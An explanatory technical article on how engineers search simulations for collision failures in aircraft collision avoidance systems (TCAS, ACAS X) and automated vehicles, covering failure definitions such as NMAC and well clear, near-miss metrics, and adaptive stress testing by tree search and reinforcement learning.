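# Finding Collision Failures in Simulation Before Deployment: Automated Vehicles and Aircraft Collision Avoidance

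## What is tested, and why collisions are sought in simulation

Engineers search for collisions in simulation by running safety-critical software many times in simulated traffic to find the circumstances in which it fails to prevent a crash. They test aircraft collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and automated vehicles, whose software does the driving. Both must act within seconds in situations that almost never arise, so developers who waited for real crashes would have too few to learn from and would discover failures too late.

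### Aircraft: TCAS and ACAS X

Several layers of protection help keep airliners from colliding. Airspace rules send eastbound flights to odd altitudes and westbound flights to even ones, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart within that structure. The last layer is a collision avoidance system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working in parallel with the controllers and being most active in the final minute before a possible collision.

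The system in general use is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to compute each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed. Its alerts depend mainly on time rather than distance. TCAS divides the distance between the two aircraft by their closing speed to get tau, the approximate time to closest approach, as the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains in *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011). Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the threshold for an instruction to the pilot is 25 seconds, which two aircraft closing at 480 knots reach when they are about 3.3 nautical miles apart. A similar test applies to altitude. Fixed distance thresholds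 supplement both tests, because two aircraft that drift together slowly can come very close while tau stays high.

When an intruder meets the tests, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about vertical speed such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". To choose one, TCAS projects the intruder's present track in a straight line to the point of closest approach and computes where its own aircraft would be at that moment after a standard climb and after a standard descent. It chooses the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, unless that means crossing the intruder's altitude and the other direction leaves enough room. Then it selects the mildest instruction in that direction that gives the required separation, which is 350 feet in the altitude band just mentioned. Many other rules determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory.

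All of this depends on how the pilot responds. The calculation assumes a five-second reaction time, followed by an acceleration of a quarter of *g* up to 1,500 feet per minute. A level aircraft that receives a climb advisory 25 seconds before closest approach therefore gains about 460 feet by then. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, the gain shrinks to roughly 335 feet, which still avoids a collision but falls short of the target. The FAA also notes that the intruder may report its altitude wrongly or manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advisory. Its safety study found that TCAS would induce some critical near mid-air collisions, although the total with TCAS was less than a tenth of the number without it.

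ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, issues the same kind of vertical advisories as TCAS. Each state in the table combines the aircraft's relative altitude, their two vertical speeds, the advisory already in force and the time left before they lose horizontal separation. For every state the table holds a cost for each possible advisory, and the system issues the cheapest. Engineers compute the costs beforehand by dynamic programming, a method that starts from the moment of possible collision and works backwards:

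*J*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · min *J*(*s*′, *a*′)

*J* is the total expected cost of advisory *a* in state *s*, and *c* is the immediate penalty. For each state *s*′ that may follow, the sum includes its probability *P* multiplied by the lowest expected cost of any advisory *a*′ available there. The probabilities include random accelerations by the intruder and a random delay in the pilot's response, so the table allows for a range of futures, unlike the straight-line projections. Because the sensors do not give the exact state in flight, ACAS X averages the costs over the states consistent with the measurements.

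A collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The small penalties are there to limit unnecessary alarms. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision avoidance devices that worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that in busy airspace they would produce so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop believing them. Raising the penalty on alerts makes them less frequent but also makes the system somewhat less safe. In a simplified table that Katz and colleagues present, the best choice for two aircraft flying level at nearly the same height is at first to wait until it becomes clearer which will end up above the other. That choice is right on average but will occasionally be wrong.

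ACAS X nevertheless improved on TCAS, with fewer alerts and a lower risk of collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which the number of alerts, counted by aircraft, fell from 252,656 to 121,267 over the same 293,101 simulated encounters. On three other sets of encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) fell by 17 to 54 percent. The paper adds that some risk must remain because surveillance is noisy, pilots can be slow to respond, and the alert rate has to be tolerable. Testers who search hard enough should therefore expect to find failures in ACAS X, and the main interest is in what kinds of failures they find.

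### Automated vehicles

An automated vehicle's software controls the steering and brakes directly. Engineers commonly divide it into stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some newer designs, called end-to-end models, merge the stages into one neural network. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that these models are hard to interpret, which makes their failures hard to foresee.

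An automated vehicle can crash even when every stage works as its designers intended. Liu and colleagues give the example of a human driver who cuts aggressively into the automated vehicle's lane. Even if perception registers the manoeuvre accurately, the vehicle must still brake in time or swerve, and if it brakes hard, the car behind may run into it. The automated vehicle may also have made the cut-in more likely by lingering in the other driver's blind spot. Tests of perception alone, or of the planner alone with the other cars on fixed trajectories, would not reveal these problems.

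The simulator has to run in a closed loop, in which the software responds to sensor readings generated from its surroundings, other road users respond to the software, and new readings follow. Replaying a recording of real traffic is not enough, because the drivers in it were responding to whatever vehicle was there at the time. Once the software under test brakes a second earlier than that vehicle did, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the other drivers would have done. Aircraft simulations also need a closed loop, because two aircraft equipped with collision avoidance systems exchange messages so that the systems do not send both in the same vertical direction.

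### Why real traffic supplies too few collisions

According to Katz and colleagues, jet transports worldwide now fly more than 75 million hours a year and collide in mid-air about once in 650 million hours. That is one collision every eight or nine years across all airlines and types of equipment. Test flights can't supply the missing collision data, because their crews have to keep a safe separation throughout. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes a comparison of a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS that used simulated close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, or some 400 years of the world's present jet traffic. Road crashes are far more common, but Liu and colleagues still estimate that a meaningful evaluation would take billions of miles of driving. Those miles would expose the public to an untested system, and after each software change the developer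 would have to ask how much of the record still counted. Engineers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternately evaluating its logic and altering it, and only simulation is fast enough for that kind of cycle.

### The parts of a simulated encounter

Researchers who search for failures share a few terms, many of them set out by Lee and colleagues. The table below applies these terms to two encounters. In the first, two airliners approach each other nearly head-on at about 8,000 feet, one flying level and the other descending. In the second, the cut-in, a driver moves into an automated car's lane, with a third car behind.

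| Term | Meaning | Two airliners | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A program that advances the system and its surroundings together, step by step | Both aircraft, with their sensors, pilots and collision avoidance systems | The road and all three cars |
| System under test | The software whose failures the tester seeks | The TCAS or ACAS X logic | The driving software |
| Disturbance | Anything uncertain that the simulator can vary | A pilot's turn or change of vertical speed | How sharply the other driver steers; an error in the measured gap |
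| Disturbance model | The probability distribution that says how likely each disturbance is | A statistical model of how aircraft fly, based on radar tracks | The spread of lane changes in recorded traffic |
| Path | One simulated run: its disturbances and the states they lead to | Fifty seconds of flight in one-second steps | Ten seconds of driving |
| Failure event | The set of simulator states that count as failure | A near mid-air collision | Contact between the automated car and another vehicle |

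The tester leaves the system under test alone and varies only the disturbances, so the failures a search can find depend on which disturbances the tester allows to vary. In their experiments on ACAS X, Lee and colleagues randomized how the pilots intended to fly. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after a later one. The search therefore could not find failures caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who hesitates for ten seconds, though such failures may well occur in service.

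The disturbance model matters as much, because it alone determines whether a run counts as ordinary or far-fetched. Engineers can fit it to data or base it on expert judgement.

### Three tasks that are easily confused

A tester can use a simulator to search for any failure, search for the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. People often confuse these goals, and a result for one is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

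Falsification is the search for any path that ends in the failure event. One example is enough to show that the system can fail, but examples are easy to find. Lee and colleagues note that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late to be avoided, and testers learn little about the software from such a crash.

Adaptive stress testing adds the disturbance model to the search and looks for the most likely path that ends in a failure. A path's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances, *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) · *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) · …, where *x* is the disturbance and *s* the state at each step. A slightly late lane change therefore scores higher than the last-moment swerve. For disturbances that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, each factor is a probability density, so the product can be used to rank paths but not to tell how often each would occur.

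An estimate of the probability of failure must include the combined probability of all failure paths, however unlikely each one is. If one driving program has a single way to crash, with a chance of one in a million per trip, and another has a thousand separate ways, each with a chance of one in a hundred million, the second crashes ten times as often. A search for the most likely failure would nevertheless make the first look a hundred times worse.

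The find rate, the share of searches that end in a failure, is no substitute for this estimate, because a better search algorithm raises the find rate without changing how dangerous the system under test is. If a search finds no failure, one may still exist, and ruling that out requires a mathematical proof.

### From radar tracks to stress testing

This field first used simulation to develop TCAS. After the FAA decided in 1981 to develop the system, its engineers ran millions of simulations to improve protection while limiting nuisance advisories. From the 1980s, they drew the simulated encounters from statistical models, based mainly on radar data, of how aircraft behave near one another. Before ACAS X was developed, researchers extended these models with nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

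Random draws from an encounter model seldom produce a collision when the system is good. In 2015 Lee, Kochenderfer and others introduced adaptive stress testing, a directed search for collisions. As members of the ACAS X validation team, they ran it on prototypes from the FAA and reported their findings to the developers. RTCA, the US body that writes standards for avionics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. In the same year Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer applied the method to automated cars. They searched with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

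The European Union (2025) now lets operators of larger turbine-powered aeroplanes meet its equipment rule with either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. In April 2025, a month after the approval took effect, EUROCONTROL could not yet say when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in European airspace.

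## How a collision is defined for aircraft and for road vehicles

The tester decides which simulator states count as the failure event, written *E* in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020). Aviation testers normally count a failure when one aircraft enters a cylinder of air around another, and this cylinder is much larger than any aircraft. Testers of automated vehicles usually require actual contact, and they also measure how close runs without contact came to it.

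### The near mid-air collision

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. These limits describe a cylinder around one aircraft, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet high. Two aircraft that pass 300 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically do not have an NMAC, even if they are at the same altitude ten seconds later, because by then they are more than a mile apart.

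The figures go back to a 1983 safety study of TCAS. In a 2020 preprint, *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues report that the engineers mainly considered the size of the aircraft and, to a lesser degree, the coarse steps in which altimeters reported height. Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification in the literature for a cylinder five times as wide as it is high. Developers of ACAS Xa kept the definition, so its results can be compared with those for TCAS.

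Testing for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) requires only the positions of the two aircraft. As Katz and colleagues explain, a simulator can therefore treat each aircraft as a moving point. To detect contact, it would also need the shape of both aircraft and their pitch and bank as they passed. NMACs are also more common than collisions, so the same number of simulated encounters gives a steadier estimate of the NMAC rate than of the collision rate.

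Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC is also a collision below one in ten. A rough calculation shows why the figure is about that size. Suppose two airliners, each with a 120-foot wingspan and a height of 40 feet, meet head-on, and every miss distance inside the cylinder is equally likely. If each aircraft were a solid box, they would touch whenever the horizontal miss was under 120 feet and the vertical miss under 40. The chance of that is 120/500 × 40/100, or about 10 percent. Real aircraft fill only a small part of the box, so the true chance is lower. For two light aircraft with 36-foot wingspans and a height of 9 feet, the same calculation gives 0.65 percent, or about one in 150.

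So no single factor converts NMACs into collisions for all traffic. This matters less when testers compare two systems over the same encounters. They do this with the risk ratio, which divides the number of NMACs with a system by the number without it. Even then, the comparison assumes that the NMACs occur at similar distances in both cases. A revision could make a system more dangerous without changing the number of NMACs if it moved most of them from the edge of the cylinder to its centre.

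The two airliners that met nearly head-on at 8,000 feet in the earlier example could have an NMAC without colliding. Suppose the descending crew responds late to an advisory, and at closest approach the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically. Each wing reaches 60 feet from the centreline, so the wingtips are still about 180 feet apart. But both separations are within the NMAC limits, so the simulator records a failure and counts it the same as a head-on crash.

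A simulator that checks positions once a second could also miss a pass through the cylinder. At a closing speed of 480 knots, one aircraft moves 810 feet per second relative to the other, while a pass with a 300-foot horizontal miss crosses only 800 feet of the cylinder. The aircraft could therefore enter and leave the cylinder between two checks. Weinert and colleagues consider it acceptable to interpolate between time steps in such cases.

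The simulator applies the limits to the aircraft's true positions, which aren't available to the collision avoidance system. The altitude standard that Weinert and colleagues cite requires a reported altitude to be within 125 feet of the correct value 95 percent of the time. Two aircraft can therefore have an NMAC even when their reported altitudes are safely apart.

Pilots and investigators use "near mid-air collision" more broadly. For incident reports, the FAA counts any approach within 500 feet, without separate horizontal and vertical limits. This defines a sphere with more than three times the volume of the cylinder used in simulation, and it includes an aircraft passing 400 feet directly overhead. AOPA, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes a study that counted 24 near mid-air collisions using a 500-foot limit. Such a count cannot be compared with a count of simulated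 NMACs.

### Small drones and the "well clear" boundary

Two small drones can pass safely at distances that would be alarming for airliners, so Weinert and colleagues derived a smaller cylinder from the drones' size. They considered drones with wingspans of up to 25 feet, which covered 1,725 of the 2,438 active models in an industry database. Two of the largest side by side span 50 feet, so they set that as the horizontal limit. They set the vertical limit at 15 feet, which covers the combined height of most pairs with some allowance for banking.

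They then simulated passes at various miss distances to check how many of these smaller NMACs would be collisions. Assuming that narrow drones outnumber wide ones, they found that about 10 percent would be, which was the highest share they thought the aviation community would accept. The figure depends heavily on that assumption. By the box calculation above, two drones at the upper limits of 25 feet wide and 12 feet tall would collide in 25/50 × 12/15, or 40 percent, of such events.

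MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *sNMAC-Initial*, the code for the study, comes with a note that the assessment is initial and that the needs of the FAA and standards bodies should inform a final definition. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, by Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, already uses the 50-by-15-foot volume as its failure event in testing a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for smaller drones. The time step must be chosen more carefully with a volume this small, because two drones closing at only 60 knots cross the whole cylinder in one second.

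The "well clear" boundary is much wider than either cylinder. Pilots who fly by sight are responsible for staying well clear of other aircraft and judge the distance themselves. A drone has nobody on board to make that judgement, so standards bodies had to put numbers on it. In DO-365, the RTCA standard for systems that detect and avoid other traffic, a drone en route loses well clear when three conditions hold together:

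- The aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically.
- Their present tracks, extended in a straight line, would bring them within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- A time measure called modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds.

Modified tau adjusts the tau that TCAS uses, so that slow approaches also trigger it:

τ<sub>mod</sub> = (*r*² − 4,000²) / (*r* · *c*)

Here *r* is the horizontal distance in feet and *c* the closing speed in feet per second. The time condition holds at any speed once the aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other. For a drone and a light aircraft closing head-on at 200 knots (338 feet per second), modified tau reaches 35 seconds at about 13,000 feet (more than two nautical miles), which is 26 times the radius of the NMAC cylinder.

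RTCA (2024) refers to a later edition, DO-365C, which includes functions for the terminal area around airports, where the original boundary was not intended to apply. According to GlobalSpec, which catalogues engineering standards, some committee members were concerned from the start about how usable the definition was and about replacing "collision avoidance" with the aim of regaining well clear.

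Drone testers can use both boundaries, because staying well clear and avoiding an NMAC are different tasks. ASTM's *F3442/F3442M* (2023), a standard for drones that must avoid crewed aircraft, has safety targets for both. A drone that lets another aircraft come within 3,000 feet at the same height has failed to stay well clear but may still avoid an NMAC. Loss of well clear would be a poor failure event for TCAS. In the altitude band described earlier, TCAS doesn't instruct the pilot until about 25 seconds before closest approach, so a search would collect encounters in which TCAS was not yet due to act.

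### Contact and near misses on the road

Cars pass each other too closely for a cylinder to be useful. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes can safely have their centres 3.5 metres apart, while two cars nose to tail touch when their centres are about 4.5 metres apart. A road simulator therefore needs each vehicle's outline, commonly a rectangle seen from above, and records a collision when two outlines overlap.

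Some testers use a broader rule to keep the simulation small. In *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) ignore a road user's sideways position within a lane and count a collision whenever the automated vehicle and another road user overlap lengthwise in the same lane. Their model therefore needs fewer variables, and it can represent a pedestrian crossing the road as an agent changing lanes. But they also count a collision when a cyclist rides beside a car at the edge of the same lane, so their totals will tend to be higher than a count of real contacts.

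Contact alone says nothing about the runs that almost ended in a crash. Traffic engineers grade those with warning measures, of which two are common. For a vehicle following another in the same lane, let *d* be the gap between the bumpers and Δ*v* the speed at which the gap is closing. Time to collision (TTC) and the deceleration required to avoid a crash (DRAC) are then:

TTC = *d* / Δ*v*

DRAC = Δ*v*² / (2*d*)

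TTC is the time until contact if neither driver changes speed. DRAC is the gentlest constant braking that still prevents contact. A vehicle with constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of Δ*v*²/(2*a*) to lose the speed difference Δ*v*, and setting that distance equal to *d* gives the formula for DRAC. DRAC assumes that the vehicle in front keeps its speed and that the brakes act immediately.

For example, an automated truck might be travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car moving at 17 m/s enters its lane 14 metres ahead. The truck's software takes half a second to react, and the truck then brakes at 4 m/s².

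| Time after the cut-in | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s: the car is in the lane | 14 m | 8 m/s | 1.75 s | 2.3 m/s² |
| 0.5 s: the truck starts to brake | 10 m | 8 m/s | 1.25 s | 3.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s: TTC is at its lowest | 4 m | 4 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s: the speeds match | 2 m | 0 m/s | none | 0 m/s² |

A search that counts only collisions discards runs in which the vehicles come close but never touch. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for automated trucks and also counted near misses, which they defined as runs where the time to collision (TTC) fell below 1.5 seconds. They treated a collision as unavoidable if the deceleration rate needed to avoid a crash (DRAC) exceeded 7 m/s², the hardest the truck could brake. One set of 300 simulated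 runs produced nine collisions and another ten near misses, so including near misses more than doubled the number of events they could study.

In the collisions that Warner and colleagues examined, TTC fell below its limit an average of 2.24 seconds before impact, whereas DRAC exceeded its limit only 0.23 seconds before. Which limit a vehicle crosses first depends on the closing speed, because DRAC equals Δ*v* divided by twice the TTC. With these thresholds, the vehicle crosses the DRAC limit first if the closing speed is above 21 metres per second. A truck approaching a stationary queue at 25 metres per second has a TTC of 1.5 seconds when it is 37.5 metres away, but by then it would have to brake at 8.3 m/s². The TTC limit would therefore signal a near miss only after the crash had become inevitable. In a traffic jam, the same limit counts a vehicle closing a 1.4-metre gap at 1 metre per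 second as a near miss, though it needs to brake only very gently.

Braking capacity is a narrow test of whether a vehicle should have avoided a crash. Reference drivers and responsibility rules also account for other factors, such as how soon a careful driver would have noticed the other car.

### How severe a collision is

If the truck in the example had started to brake half a second later, the gap would have shrunk to 6 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² would then have been too weak, and the truck would have hit the car at a relative speed of 4 m/s. Warner and colleagues measure severity as the square of the vehicles' relative speed at impact, ‖*v*<sub>truck</sub> − *v*<sub>other</sub>‖², which here is 16 m²/s². For given masses, the energy that the vehicles and the people in them can absorb in a crash grows in proportion to this square.

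The severity measure distinguishes collisions that a simple count would treat as equal. In Warner and colleagues' simulations with random sensor noise, a vehicle controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple equation for following traffic, crashed in 40 percent of runs, with an average severity of 0.7, which corresponds to bumps at roughly 1 metre per second. The collisions their searches found for the commercial planner were far rarer in ordinary conditions but had average severities of 115 and 165 in the final evaluations, equivalent to impacts at 11 to 13 metres per second.

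Squared speed does not account for the vehicles' masses. If a 36-tonne truck hits a 1.5-tonne car with a speed difference of 10 metres per second and the two move on together, the car's speed changes by 9.6 metres per second. In the same collision between two equal cars, each car's speed changes by 5 metres per second. Severity is 100 in both cases, although the people in the car hit by the truck undergo nearly twice the change in speed. It would also be 100 if a vehicle struck a pedestrian at that speed, even though a pedestrian has no bodywork for protection.

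The score also leaves out the angle of impact. A car has little more than a door to absorb a blow from the side, compared with the length of its boot for a blow from behind. Two vehicles that scrape mirrors during overtaking at a relative speed of 10 metres per second also score 100. A search that rewards squared speed may therefore favour fast glancing contacts over slower impacts that would injure someone. Testers who want to rank failures by harm would have to record at least the type of road user, the masses and the point of contact.

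### What the definition does to a search

A search program tries disturbances, scores each resulting run and uses the scores to choose the next disturbances. If the score reflects only whether an NMAC occurred, a run in which two aircraft pass 510 feet apart scores no better than one in which they pass five miles apart. Until the search finds its first NMAC, the scores provide no information about which disturbances bring the aircraft closer together.

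Adding a miss distance to the score gives the search that direction. Koren and colleagues treat it as an optional term. In their example of an automated car approaching a crosswalk, they penalize each run that ends without a collision by the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. Early in training, the search learns to move the pedestrian towards the car, and it finds collisions sooner. They leave the term out of their ACAS X example.

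How the tester measures distance also matters. Warner and colleagues use the smallest distance during the run, which gives credit for a close pass even if the vehicles are far apart by the end. For aircraft, the tester has to decide how to weigh vertical distance against horizontal distance. If two aircraft pass 510 feet apart at the same height, they miss the NMAC threshold by 10 feet. The same is true if one passes 110 feet directly above the other. A search guided by straight-line distance would treat the overhead pass as much closer to a collision.

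Using miss distance to guide a search can also make the search repetitive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, examined AV-Fuzzer, a program that generates new traffic scenarios from those in which vehicles came closest to crashing. Over 100 consecutive steps, most of the collisions it found were of the same type, because it kept building new scenarios from similar ones and dropped those that were dangerous in other ways but not yet close to contact.

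Chen and colleagues therefore searched first for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other, and only then for collisions. On a straight road, with Baidu's Apollo driving software, their program found up to 12 types of collision in one run. AV-Fuzzer found 6 and another program, MOSAT, found 10. The gain over MOSAT is modest, and searching for conflicts may not be the only cause, since Chen and colleagues also introduced new ways of altering the other vehicles' speeds. Still, their result suggests that searching for an intermediate event can help testers find more types of crash.

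If loss of well clear, the wider event, is the final target, the search will return more events, most of them less serious. Seen from the front, the well clear limits of 4,000 and 450 feet enclose 36 times the area of the NMAC limits. If aircraft passed one another at random, and ignoring the time condition, there would be about 36 losses of well clear for every NMAC and more than 360 for every collision. The rates at which searches find failures are therefore not comparable when the searches define failure differently, even if they test the same software.

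### Ending the run at first contact

In Koren and colleagues' procedure, a run stops as soon as the state enters *E* or the time runs out. Chen, Zhou and Warner and their colleagues also stop at a collision. This saves computing time and suits a search whose only purpose is to reach a failure, but the tester learns nothing about what the vehicle does afterwards. The tester cannot distinguish software that stops the vehicle at once from software that fails to register the collision or drives on, dragging a pedestrian underneath, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023.

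The first contact may also be the least serious. If a car brushes a barrier at 1 metre per second and would have swerved into oncoming traffic two seconds later, the simulator records only the scrape. Similarly, a run that stops at the edge of the NMAC cylinder does not show how close the two aircraft would have come. In the example with a 300-foot miss, the simulator would stop while the aircraft were still 500 feet apart, and the tester could not tell whether the wings would have cleared each other by 180 feet or touched.

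Early stopping also distorts comparisons of likelihood. A search usually adds up the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so a run that stops earlier has fewer terms in its total. If every step contributes −10, a crash at step 100 scores −1,000 and one at step 150 scores −1,500, even though the disturbances at each step were equally likely. Warner and colleagues caution that their totals for random runs without a collision cover the full simulation, while those for crashes found by search cover only the time up to impact. Comparing the average per step, or the same number of steps from each run, would remove the effect of length.

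To test what happens after impact, the simulation would have to continue past the collision and model the crash itself, including how the vehicles move, which sensors still work and where an injured person lies. The test would also require a second failure event, such as the vehicle moving off again before it has established what it struck.

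## How adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely collision

Once the tester has defined the failure event *E*, adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely path that ends in it. Lee and colleagues state the task as a choice of disturbances *x*₀, *x*₁, … that

maximises *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) · *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) · … · *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ ∈ *E*,

where *n* is the step at which the run ends. No formula gives the answer, because each state depends on how the system under test responded to the earlier disturbances, and testers can find that out only by running the simulator. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the task as reinforcement learning. A learning program picks a disturbance at every step of a run and receives a number, the reward. Over many runs it adjusts its picks to raise the total.

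### The reward

The program receives:

- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step before the end of the run
- *R*<sub>E</sub>, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in the failure event
- −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance, if the run ends without a failure

The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, while the likelihood of a path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Among paths that end in failure, the one with the largest sum of logarithms is therefore the most likely.

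Lee and colleagues conclude that maximising this reward solves the original problem, provided that the gap between *R*<sub>E</sub> and −*d* is large enough. If the gap is too small, a sufficiently likely safe path can score higher than every collision, because the reward only penalises safe paths, whereas the original problem excludes them. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, therefore call maximising the reward a softened version of the original problem.

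In a small example, a car drives beside a barrier 3 metres away, and at each of three steps a position error moves it *x* metres closer. The errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The car hits the barrier if the errors add up to at least 3, which happens in about 4.2 percent of random runs. The log density of a path is −2.76 − (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃²)/2. The table gives the scores of four paths, with the miss distance (3 minus the sum of the errors) weighted by 0.1.

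| Errors | Outcome | Log density | Score if *R*<sub>E</sub> = 0 | Score if *R*<sub>E</sub> = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Safe | −2.76 | −3.06 | −3.06 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Safe | −2.77 | −3.04 | −3.04 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Collision | −4.26 | −4.26 | 5.74 |
| (3, 0, 0) | Collision | −7.26 | −7.26 | 2.74 |

The most likely collision is (1, 1, 1). Its density is about 20 times that of (3, 0, 0), because one large error is much less likely than three moderate ones. But with *R*<sub>E</sub> = 0, the highest-scoring path is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which leaves the car 2.7 metres from the barrier. A perfect search would report this path, and the tester might conclude that no collision exists. With *R*<sub>E</sub> = 10, the collision scores highest by a wide margin.

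In this example, any *R*<sub>E</sub> above about 1.2 is enough. In general, *R*<sub>E</sub> plus the miss penalty must exceed the difference in log likelihood between any safe path and the most likely collision. The tester does not know that difference before the search, so the practical choice is to make the sum very large. In their ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance at closest approach as *d*. If they measured it in feet, every encounter without a near mid-air collision (NMAC) lost at least 100 points, equivalent to dividing its likelihood by e¹⁰⁰.

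Widening the gap beyond a certain point makes no difference in theory, but it can in practice, because a learning program only estimates the rewards and a penalty of thousands can obscure differences of a few points in likelihood. When Warner and colleagues raised the fixed penalty for a run without a collision from 500 to 10,000, collisions rose from 45 to 96 percent of runs, though not steadily, and the average log-probability fell from −2,465 to −5,360.

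### Tree search on random-number seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X to Lee and colleagues as a compiled program whose internal state they could neither read nor set. The search, however, has to return to a promising moment and try something else from there. They made this possible by controlling the simulator's random-number generator, which always produces the same numbers when started from the same integer, called a seed. A list of seeds, one per step, therefore determines the whole run, and replaying the list from the start returns the simulator to the same hidden state.

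The simulator needs only three commands, which reset it, advance it one step using a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. After each step, it returns the likelihood of the disturbance it drew, whether the failure event occurred, and the miss distance. All its randomness must come from the seed, or replaying the same seeds will not reproduce the same run.

Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree in which each branch is a seed that the program has tried at that point. For every branch the program stores the number of visits and the average total reward that followed. One iteration runs like this:

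1. The program resets the simulator and starts at the root of the tree.
2. At each point it compares the number of seeds already tried there with *k* · *N*<sup>α</sup>, where *N* is the number of visits to that point. If there are fewer, it draws a new seed at random and follows it. This step is called progressive widening.
3. Otherwise it selects the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*), where *Q* is the seed's average reward and *n* the number of times the program has tried it.
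4. When it arrives at a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point. This is the expansion.
5. From there it performs a rollout, picking seeds at random until the run ends.
6. It updates the averages along the branch. If the total reward is the highest so far, it saves the complete list of seeds, which the tester can replay afterwards to watch the encounter.

Widening is necessary because the disturbances are continuous, so each new seed gives a disturbance that the program has not tried before. Without a limit on new seeds, the program would never visit a branch twice, and each average would come from a single run. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues set *k* to 0.5 and α to 0.85 and ran 2,000 iterations of at most 50 steps. By the end, the root has about 320 branches, which average about six visits each.

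The selection rule makes the program try some seeds more often than others. Suppose the program has visited a point 100 times. It has tried seed A 20 times, with an average reward of −60, and seed B only twice, with an average of −150. With *c* = 100, the value Lee and colleagues used, A's total is −60 + 48 = −12 and B's is −150 + 152 = 2, so the program tries B again. If that try also earns −150, B's total drops to −26 and the program returns to A.

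In the original method, described by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, the program committed to the best first seed, then searched again for the second, and so on. The later version always searches from the start and keeps the best complete run, because that run often comes from a rollout, which the tree does not store. The original reward also gave minus infinity to any run without a failure. This ranks every collision above every safe run, but a single safe run would pull a branch's average down to minus infinity, so the reward does not suit a method that averages.

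### Neural networks as the searcher

Consecutive seeds, such as 4,812 and 4,813, produce unrelated disturbances, so tree search can keep a good disturbance but cannot adjust it slightly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) replaced the tree search with a neural network that can make such small adjustments.

In the simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk. At each step, a neural network receives the position and speed of every pedestrian relative to the car. It outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the disturbances, which are each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. After a batch of runs, the program estimates whether each disturbance led to more reward than usual from that state, then changes the network to make the better disturbances more probable. The training method,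 trust region policy optimization, limits how far the distribution may shift in one update, so a misleading batch can't change it much.

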